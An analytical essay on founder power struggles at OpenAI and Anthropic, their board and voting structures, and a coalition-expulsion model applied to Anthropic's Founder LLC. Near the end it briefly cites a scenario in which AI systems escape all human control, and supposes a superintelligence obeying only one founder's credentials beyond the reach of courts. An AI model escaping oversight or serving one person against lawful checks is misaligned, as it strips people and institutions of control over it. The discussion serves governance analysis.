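Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the proposed structure. On 19 September they were considering their final commitment, but the next day they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. They feared he would keep control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

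Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared the worry, and thought it foolish to build a company that would let Musk create one when they could choose another structure. They were willing to give up equity and personal control, and even to make themselves easy to fire.

Brockman and Sutskever also rejected Musk's reassurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. The studies of start-ups found that companies usually replace founders more easily once the product works, and Brockman and Sutskever expected the same to happen to them.

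The email also raised doubts about Altman. Its writers praised him for holding firm on control when they had been ready to ignore the problem, and said he had acted as a counterbalance to Musk. But they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* drew attention to these doubts because Altman later became chief executive.

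Brockman and Sutskever also blamed themselves, admitting that they had not pressed the question of control because they expected their shares to make them rich within a few years. Investors often count on the prospect of wealth when they offer a founder money in exchange for power, and here it almost worked, even though Brockman and Sutskever thought they were deciding the future of the world.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to an earlier post by OpenAI, Musk withheld money during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries.

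### How Musk left

Musk then asked for influence over the nonprofit instead. In early October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise that the two men would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. They never accepted these terms. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives this account alongside Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers had obtained for his lawsuit.

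On 6 November Brockman wrote of Musk in the notes that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI confirms that the others privately considered removing Musk from the board, since his departure would have made it easier to agree on a new structure. They decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong to kick him out.

In January 2018, Musk argued that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that only a major expansion of OpenAI or of the AI work at Tesla, his car company, could save it. The other founders did not want to work at Tesla. Musk resigned as co-chair in February and told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. He was therefore not ousted, although the people who wanted him gone got the same result.

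Each side had something the other needed. Musk had the money, and according to Brockman's notes, he complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of OpenAI's cash donations. Brockman and Sutskever had the technical skill and the trust of the researchers. Although Musk could stop paying, he could not make them work for a company he controlled.

### Two versions of 2017, and a verdict on neither

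Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He alleged that he had given money to a charity, which his co-founders then turned into a business for their own benefit. According to a court filing quoted by OpenAI, Musk insisted that any new company must support the nonprofit's mission, while the others secretly planned a for-profit without him. The filing relies heavily on Brockman's notes. In one passage, he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

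OpenAI replies that Musk took these lines out of context. Its notes of a call in September 2017 record Musk asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company that was still essentially philanthropic, and saying that the nonprofit should continue "in some form". OpenAI says Brockman's worry about stealing the nonprofit concerned a deal that he and Sutskever then turned down. They thought it would be dishonest to accept Musk's conditions for keeping OpenAI a nonprofit and then convert it a few months later.

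The documents support parts of both stories. Musk wanted a for-profit in 2017 and had his wealth manager register one, so he cannot fairly say that he objected to the idea itself. But according to the notes, Brockman expected that Musk would one day accuse the others, correctly, of hiding their plans. OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk in March 2019. OpenAI says that it sent him the announcement in advance, that he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the new arm, and that he declined several offers of shares.

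Some of OpenAI's most striking claims about Musk rest on his opponents' memories. They recall him saying he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed succession. Neither remark appears in the emails OpenAI published, so both deserve less weight than his written demands.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims (Fortune, 2026). The judge was free to disagree with the advisory jury, but she accepted its unanimous finding that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

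The verdict therefore left most of the dispute undecided. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity, or had enriched themselves by doing so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not need to decide whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had helped them, or whether Musk had damaged his own case by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff. Musk insisted that the only question was when his co-founders had stolen the charity, and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

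Besides seeking money, Musk asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo its conversion into a for-profit business, according to Daily Sabah. If he had won, he would have ousted a fellow co-founder eight years after leaving the board himself.

### The group that founded Anthropic

A second group began leaving OpenAI in December 2020, when Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, resigned. Several colleagues left with him or soon after, and in 2021 the group founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. None of them was an original founder of OpenAI, but some had led its most important research.

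Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him disagreed with its leaders about the organisation's direction and how to make AI safe. He has since denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

Amodei's group left voluntarily rather than being ousted, and their departure did not change who had the legal right to make decisions at OpenAI. But it removed some of the employees most likely to oppose Altman later, and they now had their own company to run. They could start Anthropic because they could take their knowledge with them and investors were willing to fund them. The company raised $124 million in its first few months.

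Dissatisfied employees who lost an argument could also leave instead of fighting. Amodei's group didn't have to win over OpenAI's board or remove Altman, and Altman didn't have to expel them.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The fight over Altman's own position came in November 2023. OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of that year, but Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left by the summer. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever remained, along with three directors who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

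On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and took him off the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman and asked him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours.

The vote was four to two. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job. The three earlier resignations mattered as much, because Altman would have won five to four if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had still been directors and had supported him. In the earlier example of a five-member board, Eli was safe while his co-founder supported him. Altman kept the support of one co-founder but lost his job because another turned against him.

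The board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples, but some came out two years later, when Sutskever testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit. In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also said that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly to Altman.

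Sutskever had doubted Altman since at least 2017, when he and Brockman questioned Altman's motives in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman took opposite sides when the board fired Altman in 2023.

### How the staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

Murati became interim chief executive, but over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

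The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter calling on the directors to resign and reinstate both men. The signatories said that if the board refused, they might join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and eventually more than 700 of roughly 770 employees did. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

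Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board had three members: D'Angelo, who kept his seat; Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair; and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Brockman returned as president, but at first neither he nor Altman got his board seat back.

The board's legal power to dismiss Altman was never in much doubt, because its members had the votes and no shareholder could outvote them. But they could not run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft made it easy for the staff to leave together.

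A researcher who resigns alone gives up her colleagues, her computers and often valuable shares, and the company carries on without her. This changes when someone offers her and all her colleagues jobs in the same place. If 700 others are ready to leave, the company may soon be worth very little, so signing becomes safer with each new name. Microsoft could make such an offer because it had the money, already supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology.

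The staff had money at stake too. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and investors were unlikely to pay that without Altman. The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted him back, but it reveals little about their reasons. Some were loyal to him, some wanted to protect their savings, and others probably did not trust a board that would not explain itself.

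Toner has argued that fear also played a part. In a May 2024 interview, she said that employees had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some feared he would retaliate if they did not support him. She also gave more detail about the board's reasons, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors or misled them, that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In an article for The Economist, she and McCauley concluded that companies like OpenAI could not be trusted to govern themselves because the pressure for profit was too strong.

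The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusions that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or its finances. Altman then rejoined the board. The finding that the directors had the right to dismiss him is compatible with Toner's account, but OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't judge how the firm weighed her complaints.

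The letter also accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The staff cited this as proof that the board was unfit. But the nonprofit's duty was to its mission, and a board that would never risk the company's survival could not have enforced that duty against a determined chief executive. Employees and investors stood to lose far more from the company's destruction than the outside directors did.

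In 2017 Musk told his co-founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever disagreed because he thought the company would come to matter more than any individual. Six years later, 700 employees threatened to leave together and overturned the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, which Sutskever had voted for. OpenAI might have been able to replace any one of them, but it could not replace them all at once. Employees may lose this leverage once AI can do their work.

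### The founders who remain

OpenAI named 11 founders when it launched. They were Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba.

| Date | Founders at OpenAI | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 11 | All of the founders |
| End of 2018 | 5 | Altman, Brockman, Schulman, Sutskever, Zaremba |
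| November 2023, before the dismissal | 6 | The same five and Karpathy, who had returned |
| End of 2024 | 3 | Altman, Brockman, Zaremba |
| End of March 2026 | 2, and 1 at its nonprofit | Altman and Brockman, with Zaremba at the nonprofit |

Brockman took a leave of absence in August 2024 and returned that November. Some journalists counted his leave as a departure and reported during those months that only two founders were left. In March 2026, Zaremba became head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, according to Fortune (2026). He counts as a remaining founder only if "OpenAI" includes the foundation as well as the business.

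Most of the founders who left took other jobs. Karpathy first left for Tesla in 2017 after Musk recruited him, and Schulman went to Anthropic in 2024. Sutskever came closest to being pushed out. He lost his board seat in the settlement that brought Altman back, and in May 2024 he left to start his own company. He appears to have left willingly, but only after losing a struggle over who would run OpenAI.

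The fall from 11 founders to two or three is weaker evidence of a steady concentration of power than it seems, because most of the founders were researchers or engineers who never had a vote on the board. In 2017, the people who could decide OpenAI's future were mainly Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Of those four, Altman and Brockman are still there, but both left the board at some point and had to rely on other people to bring them back.

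### Who can now remove the chief executive

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the shares, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in January 2026. Altman received no shares in the conversion.

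The Foundation has far more power than its stake suggests. Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps these powers as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general demanded the same powers for the Foundation before agreeing not to object to the conversion. SpaceX's Class B shares give Musk a similar right to choose most of its directors, but at OpenAI a charity holds that right.

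The company's board would therefore normally decide, by majority vote, whether to dismiss the chief executive. If the board refused, the Foundation's directors could replace its members with people who would agree to the dismissal.

The second step adds little protection when the same people sit on both boards. After the conversion, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company. If the company's board has seven members and the Foundation's board has those seven plus one other person, the Foundation needs five votes to act, and at least four must come from company directors. Those four are already a majority of the company's board and could dismiss the chief executive directly. The Foundation would be a real second check only if more of its directors had no seat on the company's board.

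Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). The board tried to assert itself in 2023, but its failure strengthens his point. Taylor, who joined the board as part of the settlement with Altman, still chaired the Foundation when he wrote its March 2026 update.

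The new structure gives the directors one advantage over their predecessors, which is that their powers are now part of written agreements with two state governments. An investor or executive who tried to take those powers away might have to face an attorney general in court, though such agreements cannot stop employees from resigning.

An IPO would not necessarily weaken the Foundation, because buyers of ordinary shares would have no say over the company's directors while the Class N arrangement lasted. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but has since ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

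Altman is still chief executive, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report in The Verge that by August 2026 Brockman was running OpenAI's daily operations and had taken on more of them as other executives left. A board that wanted to dismiss Altman would have to consider Brockman too. When the board tried to remove Altman and keep Brockman in 2023, Brockman resigned the same day.

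## Control shared by seven at Anthropic, and when a majority expels a minority

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI rather than fight for control of it, now have special votes to protect them from their board, which OpenAI's founders do not. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest IPO in history. It raised $81 billion at $83 a share and was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day, according to the Hindustan Times.

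Meta and SpaceX each have dual-class shares that give one man a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, seven people hold a majority together and vote among themselves on how to use it. This arrangement is probably the closest existing example of a small group jointly controlling a company that is trying to build very powerful AI.

### One share and seven votes

The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. They are the members of Founder LLC, which holds Anthropic's only Class F share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters but has no claim on profits. According to Financial Express, each founder who remains a member has one vote on how the LLC casts the share's votes, and the majority decides. Investors who buy ordinary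 Class A shares have the other 49.9 per cent between them, however many shares they buy.

Any four founders can therefore decide a shareholder vote, as Protos pointed out. The other three could still vote their own Class A shares against them, but those shares give each founder only about 1.6 per cent of the company's votes.

The founders needed special votes because they had sold so much of the company. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders and that Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of it. *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* (The Next Web) notes that the founders had also divided their shares almost equally, which left each with a modest stake. After the flotation each had about 3.2 per cent of the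 Class A shares, so all seven voting together would have had about 22 per cent of the votes without the Class F share. That share lets four of them, who together own perhaps 8 per cent of the company, outvote everyone else.

Unlike Zuckerberg's majority at Meta, the Class F share's 50.1 per cent of the vote is fixed, and Anthropic told investors that nothing would dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A founder who sells many of their shares can lose their place in the group, but the group's voting power stays the same.

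Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company concedes in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't a member of Founder LLC. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company told the press it was still fair to call him a co-founder. This wasn't an ouster, because the Class F share was new and Mann had no such vote to lose. But somebody still had to decide which founders would share control, and that decision excluded him.

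### The trust that chooses most of the board

The founders control most shareholder votes but not most of the board. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, so any four founders can choose them. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these three seats.

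| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Choose four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Choose the other three | Any four founders |
| Pass or defeat an ordinary shareholder proposal | Any four founders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the directors |
| Merge with another company | Normally the directors and the shareholders together, so the founders have a veto |

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit explains, but its four directors could if they all agreed. Founder LLC could then keep him on the board, though not in his job. Neither the founders nor the trust has full control, because each lacks a power that the other has.

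This balance depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the rules that applied in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so if the board had split along those lines over whether to dismiss him, his own casting vote could have kept him in his job.

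The trust should have five members, none of them an employee or investor. In August 2026 it had three, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. There is no evidence that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee. But if trustees can move into executive jobs, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives whose board they choose.

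Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects the trust from a hostile takeover by shareholders, but also means outsiders can't replace trustees who neglect their duties. The trust's governing agreement was not public when loops wrote about it. He presumed that the agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, since the company's charter offered no way to override the trust.

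Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees don't also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. But if they tried to remove a popular chief executive, they would face the same practical problem as OpenAI's board did in 2023. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that episode while asking who could actually say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The trust's directors could on paper, but in practice they would need enough of the staff to be willing to work for whoever replaced Amodei.

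### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Pursuing the mission sometimes means giving up revenue, and the company wants to be able to do that without shareholders forcing it to change course. As an example, it cites its decision to use its computers for research and safety instead of building image and video generators, which would have sold well. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, but that status alone wouldn't stop impatient shareholders from electing different directors.

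The company warned investors that the founders and the trust might have different interests from other shareholders and could make decisions that lowered the share price. It also said that no public company had used quite this structure before.

Protos objected that seven people were already worryingly few, and that the public had to trust that they were fit for the role. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepted that the structure might protect long-term research, but worried that a few people's judgements about safety and acceptable use would shape Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for years. An open letter published in the week of the flotation went further, condemning a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Its signatories objected to the whole enterprise, so a better voting rule would probably not have satisfied them.

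Fortune (2026) quotes a criticism of OpenAI that also applies to Anthropic. Fried thinks people should judge a governance arrangement by imagining successors they like less than the people now in charge. He cites the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as an example of how such arrangements fail when circumstances change. Anthropic's case for its founders rests on the qualities of seven particular people, and those qualities are little evidence of how whoever holds their votes in twenty years will act.

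### How a founder loses his vote

Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying, selling too many of their shares, or being removed for "cause", a legal term that usually means serious misconduct, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million, in the IPO, but that was only 1.4 per cent of a typical founder's holding.

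The public accounts of the prospectus do not specify who decides whether there is cause. If the other founders decide, four of them could treat a founder's disagreement as misconduct and expel him. If Anthropic's board decides, the four would need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors, even if all three directors the founders choose voted with them. The expelled founder might also be able to ask a court to overturn the decision. That would probably be slow, but his colleagues would have less influence over judges than over the board or the other founders.

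As members leave, fewer people are needed to control the share.

| Members of Founder LLC | Votes needed to decide | Can the members tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | The sunset begins | |

If one of the seven founders left, a decision would still need four of the remaining six. If two retired, three of the remaining five could control the 50.1 per cent, although nobody had been ousted and no shares had changed hands. With three members left, two would be enough, so if both Amodeis were among them, the brother and sister could decide without the third.

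Anthropic's rules refer to "co-founders or their successors", so new people can apparently take over a departing founder's vote. That would keep the number of votes needed for a majority at four, but whoever names the successors would gain influence. If the founders split four to three, and the four could expel a member for cause and choose the replacement, they could replace an opponent with an ally and lead five to two. Their control would then be more secure, though the group would still have seven members and need four votes to decide.

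The sunset begins when two or fewer founders or successors remain. The Class F share then enters a transition period and eventually disappears. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which should make it harder for a new majority of shareholders to take over quickly. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a comparable rule. A sole remaining founder or successor at Anthropic would have the founders' votes only until the transition ended.

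### A model of groups that can expel their members

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied when a majority would expel a minority in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). They modeled ruling groups such as juntas and politburos, whose members cannot appeal to a higher authority. Egorov and Sonin's *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026) surveys the wider research on how such regimes survive palace coups and the collapse of their support. The 2008 model illustrates the incentives that a group's rules create, but it does not predict anything about the people at Anthropic.

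In the model, a group shares power, and any majority within it can expel everyone else. Each member wants above all to be in the group that ends up in charge, and then prefers that group to be small, because his share of its power will be larger. Members can't make binding promises, so those who expel a colleague may later expel one another.

A majority is therefore worth joining only if it will hold together after it has won. A group is stable if no majority within it would itself be stable after expelling the rest. Because each group's stability depends on that of smaller groups, we can work out which groups are stable by starting with one person and adding others.

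Suppose all members are equally powerful, and a tie is not enough to expel anyone.

A group of one is stable because nobody is left to expel its only member. A group of two is also stable because neither member is a majority. A group of three is unstable because any two members can expel the third, after which neither can expel the other.

In a group of four, it takes three members to expel the fourth. But a group of three is unstable, so one of those three would be expelled next. If that member foresees this, he will refuse to take part, and the four will stay together. Groups of five, six and seven are unstable because four members are a majority in each, and a group of four is stable. In a group of eight, four members are only half. A majority would need five, six or seven members, and none of those groups is stable, so all eight stay.

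A stable group of s members can expel the others from any larger group in which it is a majority, which means any group smaller than 2s. The next stable size is therefore 2s, so the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Suppose instead that some members are slightly stronger than others, enough to decide every tie but not enough for a smaller side to beat a larger one. A pair is no longer stable, because the stronger member can expel the weaker.

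This makes a group of three stable. Two members could still expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses. Groups of four and five are unstable because three members form a majority. A group of six is also unstable because the three strongest can beat the three weakest. A group of seven is stable because any majority that expelled the rest would have four, five or six members, and none of those groups would last. In general, if s is a stable size, the strongest s members can now win in a group of 2s as well, so the next stable size is 2s + 1 and the sequence becomes 1, 3, 7, 15.

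| Members | If ties block expulsion | If the stronger side wins ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | Stable |
| 2 | Stable | Falls to 1 |
| 3 | Falls to 2 | Stable |
| 4 | Stable | Falls to 3 |
| 5 | Falls to 4 | Falls to 3 |
| 6 | Falls to 4 | Falls to 3 |
| 7 | Falls to 4 | Stable |
| 8 | Stable | Falls to 7 |

Whether seven people can safely share power therefore depends on how ties are resolved, even though seven people who all vote can never tie. The rule matters because it determines what would happen in the smaller groups that might remain after an expulsion. If ties block expulsion, four members can expel the other three and trust one another afterwards. But the four couldn't trust one another if someone always wins a tie, so they would have no reason to expel the three.

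A casting vote protects a group of seven only if it passes to someone else whenever its holder leaves, for example by seniority. Suppose instead that only the chair can break ties, and that nobody inherits this power if she is expelled. Four of the other six members can then expel her along with the remaining two. Ties among those four would block any further expulsion, so they would be stable.

### Who would be next

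The argument depends on the next victim seeing his expulsion coming. If he can't, a group of four may not be safe even when ties block expulsion. Suppose three members expel the fourth and then draw lots to decide who goes next. Each has a two-thirds chance of ending up with half the power, for an average of a third, compared with the quarter he has now. Someone willing to gamble would therefore take part, but a member who thought exclusion would be a disaster would probably still refuse.

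Clear differences in strength make it easier to predict who will be expelled next, but they don't always favour the strongest member. Suppose three people have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any side with more than half the total strength can expel the rest. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker therefore has reason not to join, and the group is stable.

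If a fourth person with a strength of 10 joins, she is twice as strong as anyone else, but the other three can expel her because they have 12 of the total of 22. They already know that they would be stable without her. She can't save herself by offering to join one or two of them, because she would be strong enough to expel them afterwards and can't make a binding promise not to.

The founders have equal votes in Founder LLC, but a chief executive usually has more practical influence than his colleagues. In a group that followed the model's rules, that influence could make him more likely to be expelled.

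### What changes under Anthropic's rules

Adding Anthropic's sunset to the model changes which groups are stable. Suppose for simplicity that a group of one or two loses its power at once and no successors join. A group of three is then stable even if ties block expulsion, because two members who expelled the third would lose the share that gives them control.

Groups of four and five are now unstable, since three founders can expel the rest. A group of six is stable, because expelling anyone takes at least four votes, and the remaining group of four or five would not last. A group of seven can expel one founder and become a stable group of six. The sunset would therefore reduce the number of founders at risk from three to one. If the stronger side won every tie, a group of seven would be stable, as before.

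A real transition period would weaken this protection, because two founders could keep the share until the period ended. If they expected to build a superintelligence before then, they might not care about losing the share afterwards.

Anthropic's rules depart further from the model by restricting expulsion. In the model, a majority can expel a minority without cause, but four founders at Anthropic need one of the four grounds in the rules to vote out the other three. How much this protects the minority depends mostly on who judges cause. If the board decides, the trust becomes an outside referee, which the model doesn't have.

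The founders can also make promises that a court will enforce. The agreement that created Founder LLC is a contract, and a member expelled in breach of it could sue. The founders could also agree that nobody may be removed without the consent of, say, six members. Members who could rely on such an agreement would not have to predict whether their allies would later turn on one another.

Expelled members disappear from the model, but a founder who left Anthropic could still affect the company. Each founder was worth more than $20 billion after the flotation, enough to finance a rival, and would keep their Class A shares. Some staff might also follow, as colleagues did when the founders left OpenAI. The remaining founders would have to weigh these disadvantages against what they gained from the expulsion.

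Dividing the Class F share's votes among four people rather than seven would not directly make any of them richer, because the share has no claim on profits. The founders have also pledged to give 80 per cent of their personal shares in Anthropic to charity, so each would gain less from decisions that raise the share price. They may be able to keep the votes attached to the shares they give away. Dario Amodei already has the right to vote 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds, according to Financial Express.

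The pledge does not reduce the appeal of power itself. A founder's vote would still count for more in a group of four than in a group of seven. Someone who believed that his colleagues were about to make a terrible mistake with a superintelligence might want to expel them even if he had given away all his shares.

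## Is the company a closer precedent than the coup?

Anyone who thinks founder disputes are a better guide than coups has to put the argument together from parts. Forethought and 80,000 Hours don't make it, because both ask mainly what a small group with powerful AI could do to everyone else. The argument needs four premises:

1. A company will hold the first superintelligence.
2. The company's leaders will settle their disputes through votes, offices and access to the system, without force.
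3. Such disputes tend to leave fewer people in control.
4. Once the system exists, nobody will be able to stop or reverse this.

If a company holds the system and its leaders fight with votes instead of guns, founder disputes are the right comparison. Someone could accept that comparison and still conclude, citing Hewlett and Packard, that the group would last. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The comparison depends on two premises, so the chance that it is right is 0.7², or 49 per cent. The conclusion that the group also shrinks for good depends on two more, which lowers the chance to 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

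People already use the word "coup" for companies, so the word alone can't show which precedent is closer. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* lists "a management coup" among the results of OpenAI's unusual structure. Nothing at OpenAI meets Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, because nobody tried to remove a country's leader. A more useful question is whether rivals in companies and in countries can use similar means against each other and have similar things to fear.

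### Who would hold the system?

The AI Futures Project observes that if the future depends on AI, the chief executives of AI companies are in a good position to seize power. Yet neither ending of *AI 2027*, the project's earlier scenario, leaves a chief executive in charge. In one, the AI systems escape all human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI before it is too late, and the chief executive becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. Seth Herd also doubts that companies will make the final decisions. He expects that whoever leads the race will decide when AI has become too dangerous to share, and thinks that person will probably be the sitting American president.

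Whether such a committee would behave like a company board depends on who can replace its members. Suppose four of its seven members are officials the president can dismiss at will and the other three are company executives. The president can replace any official who disagrees with him, so he controls the committee from the first day, much as Zuckerberg controls Meta's board, even though the president doesn't sit on it. If he could dismiss only three of the seven, he would have to win over one of the others. The best precedent for the committee he controls may be a cabinet, whose members the head of government can dismiss, rather than a founder dispute or a coup.

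The committee members in *AI 2027* don't fight one another. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a version in which they do, and another in which the president, rather than a chief executive, takes over.

The company's internal disputes would still matter under government control. Officials might take months to understand what a company had built, and its leaders could expel a colleague in that time. The government would then negotiate with whoever was left. A chief executive might also lose his place on the committee if his board dismissed him.

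*The value of moral diversity* distinguishes takeovers by people in an AI company, by government officials, and by both together. It predicts that a small group that seizes power would be close-knit and from a similar background. Co-founders fit that description because they usually choose one another. The members of a joint group would not have chosen one another, so they might trust each other less, and founder disputes would be a poorer guide to their behavior.

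### When one founder controls access

The founder disputes in earlier sections involved no violence. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026) also recounts the 2017 quarrel among OpenAI's founders, who argued by email, threatened to leave or stop funding OpenAI, and years later fought in court. Company leaders have no soldiers and would go to prison if they used force. They accept losing a vote because banks, employees and judges act on the result.

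Suppose Lena, Marc and Nadia found an AI company and hold one vote each, so any two can decide. The company builds a superintelligence that accepts instructions only from someone with Nadia's credentials. Lena and Marc vote to have it do something Nadia opposes, and she refuses to pass on the instruction.

While the company still has engineers, Lena and Marc can fix this easily by dismissing Nadia and having the engineers issue new credentials. If the system has replaced the engineers, Lena and Marc must go to court, and this works only if a judge can make Nadia comply. If the system has given Nadia enough power to ignore the judge, their votes have no effect.

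| Situation | Legal right to decide | Who can make the system act | Fewest people who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can replace Nadia's credentials | Any two founders | Any two founders | 2 |
| Only a court can make Nadia comply | Any two founders | Any two founders, after a lawsuit | 2 |
| Nobody can make Nadia comply | Any two founders | Nadia | 1 |

Control has consolidated by the last row, although nobody has lost a vote, a share or a seat. Lena and Marc could outvote Nadia two to one at a meeting and record the result correctly. A researcher who read only the company's documents would conclude that three people still shared power.

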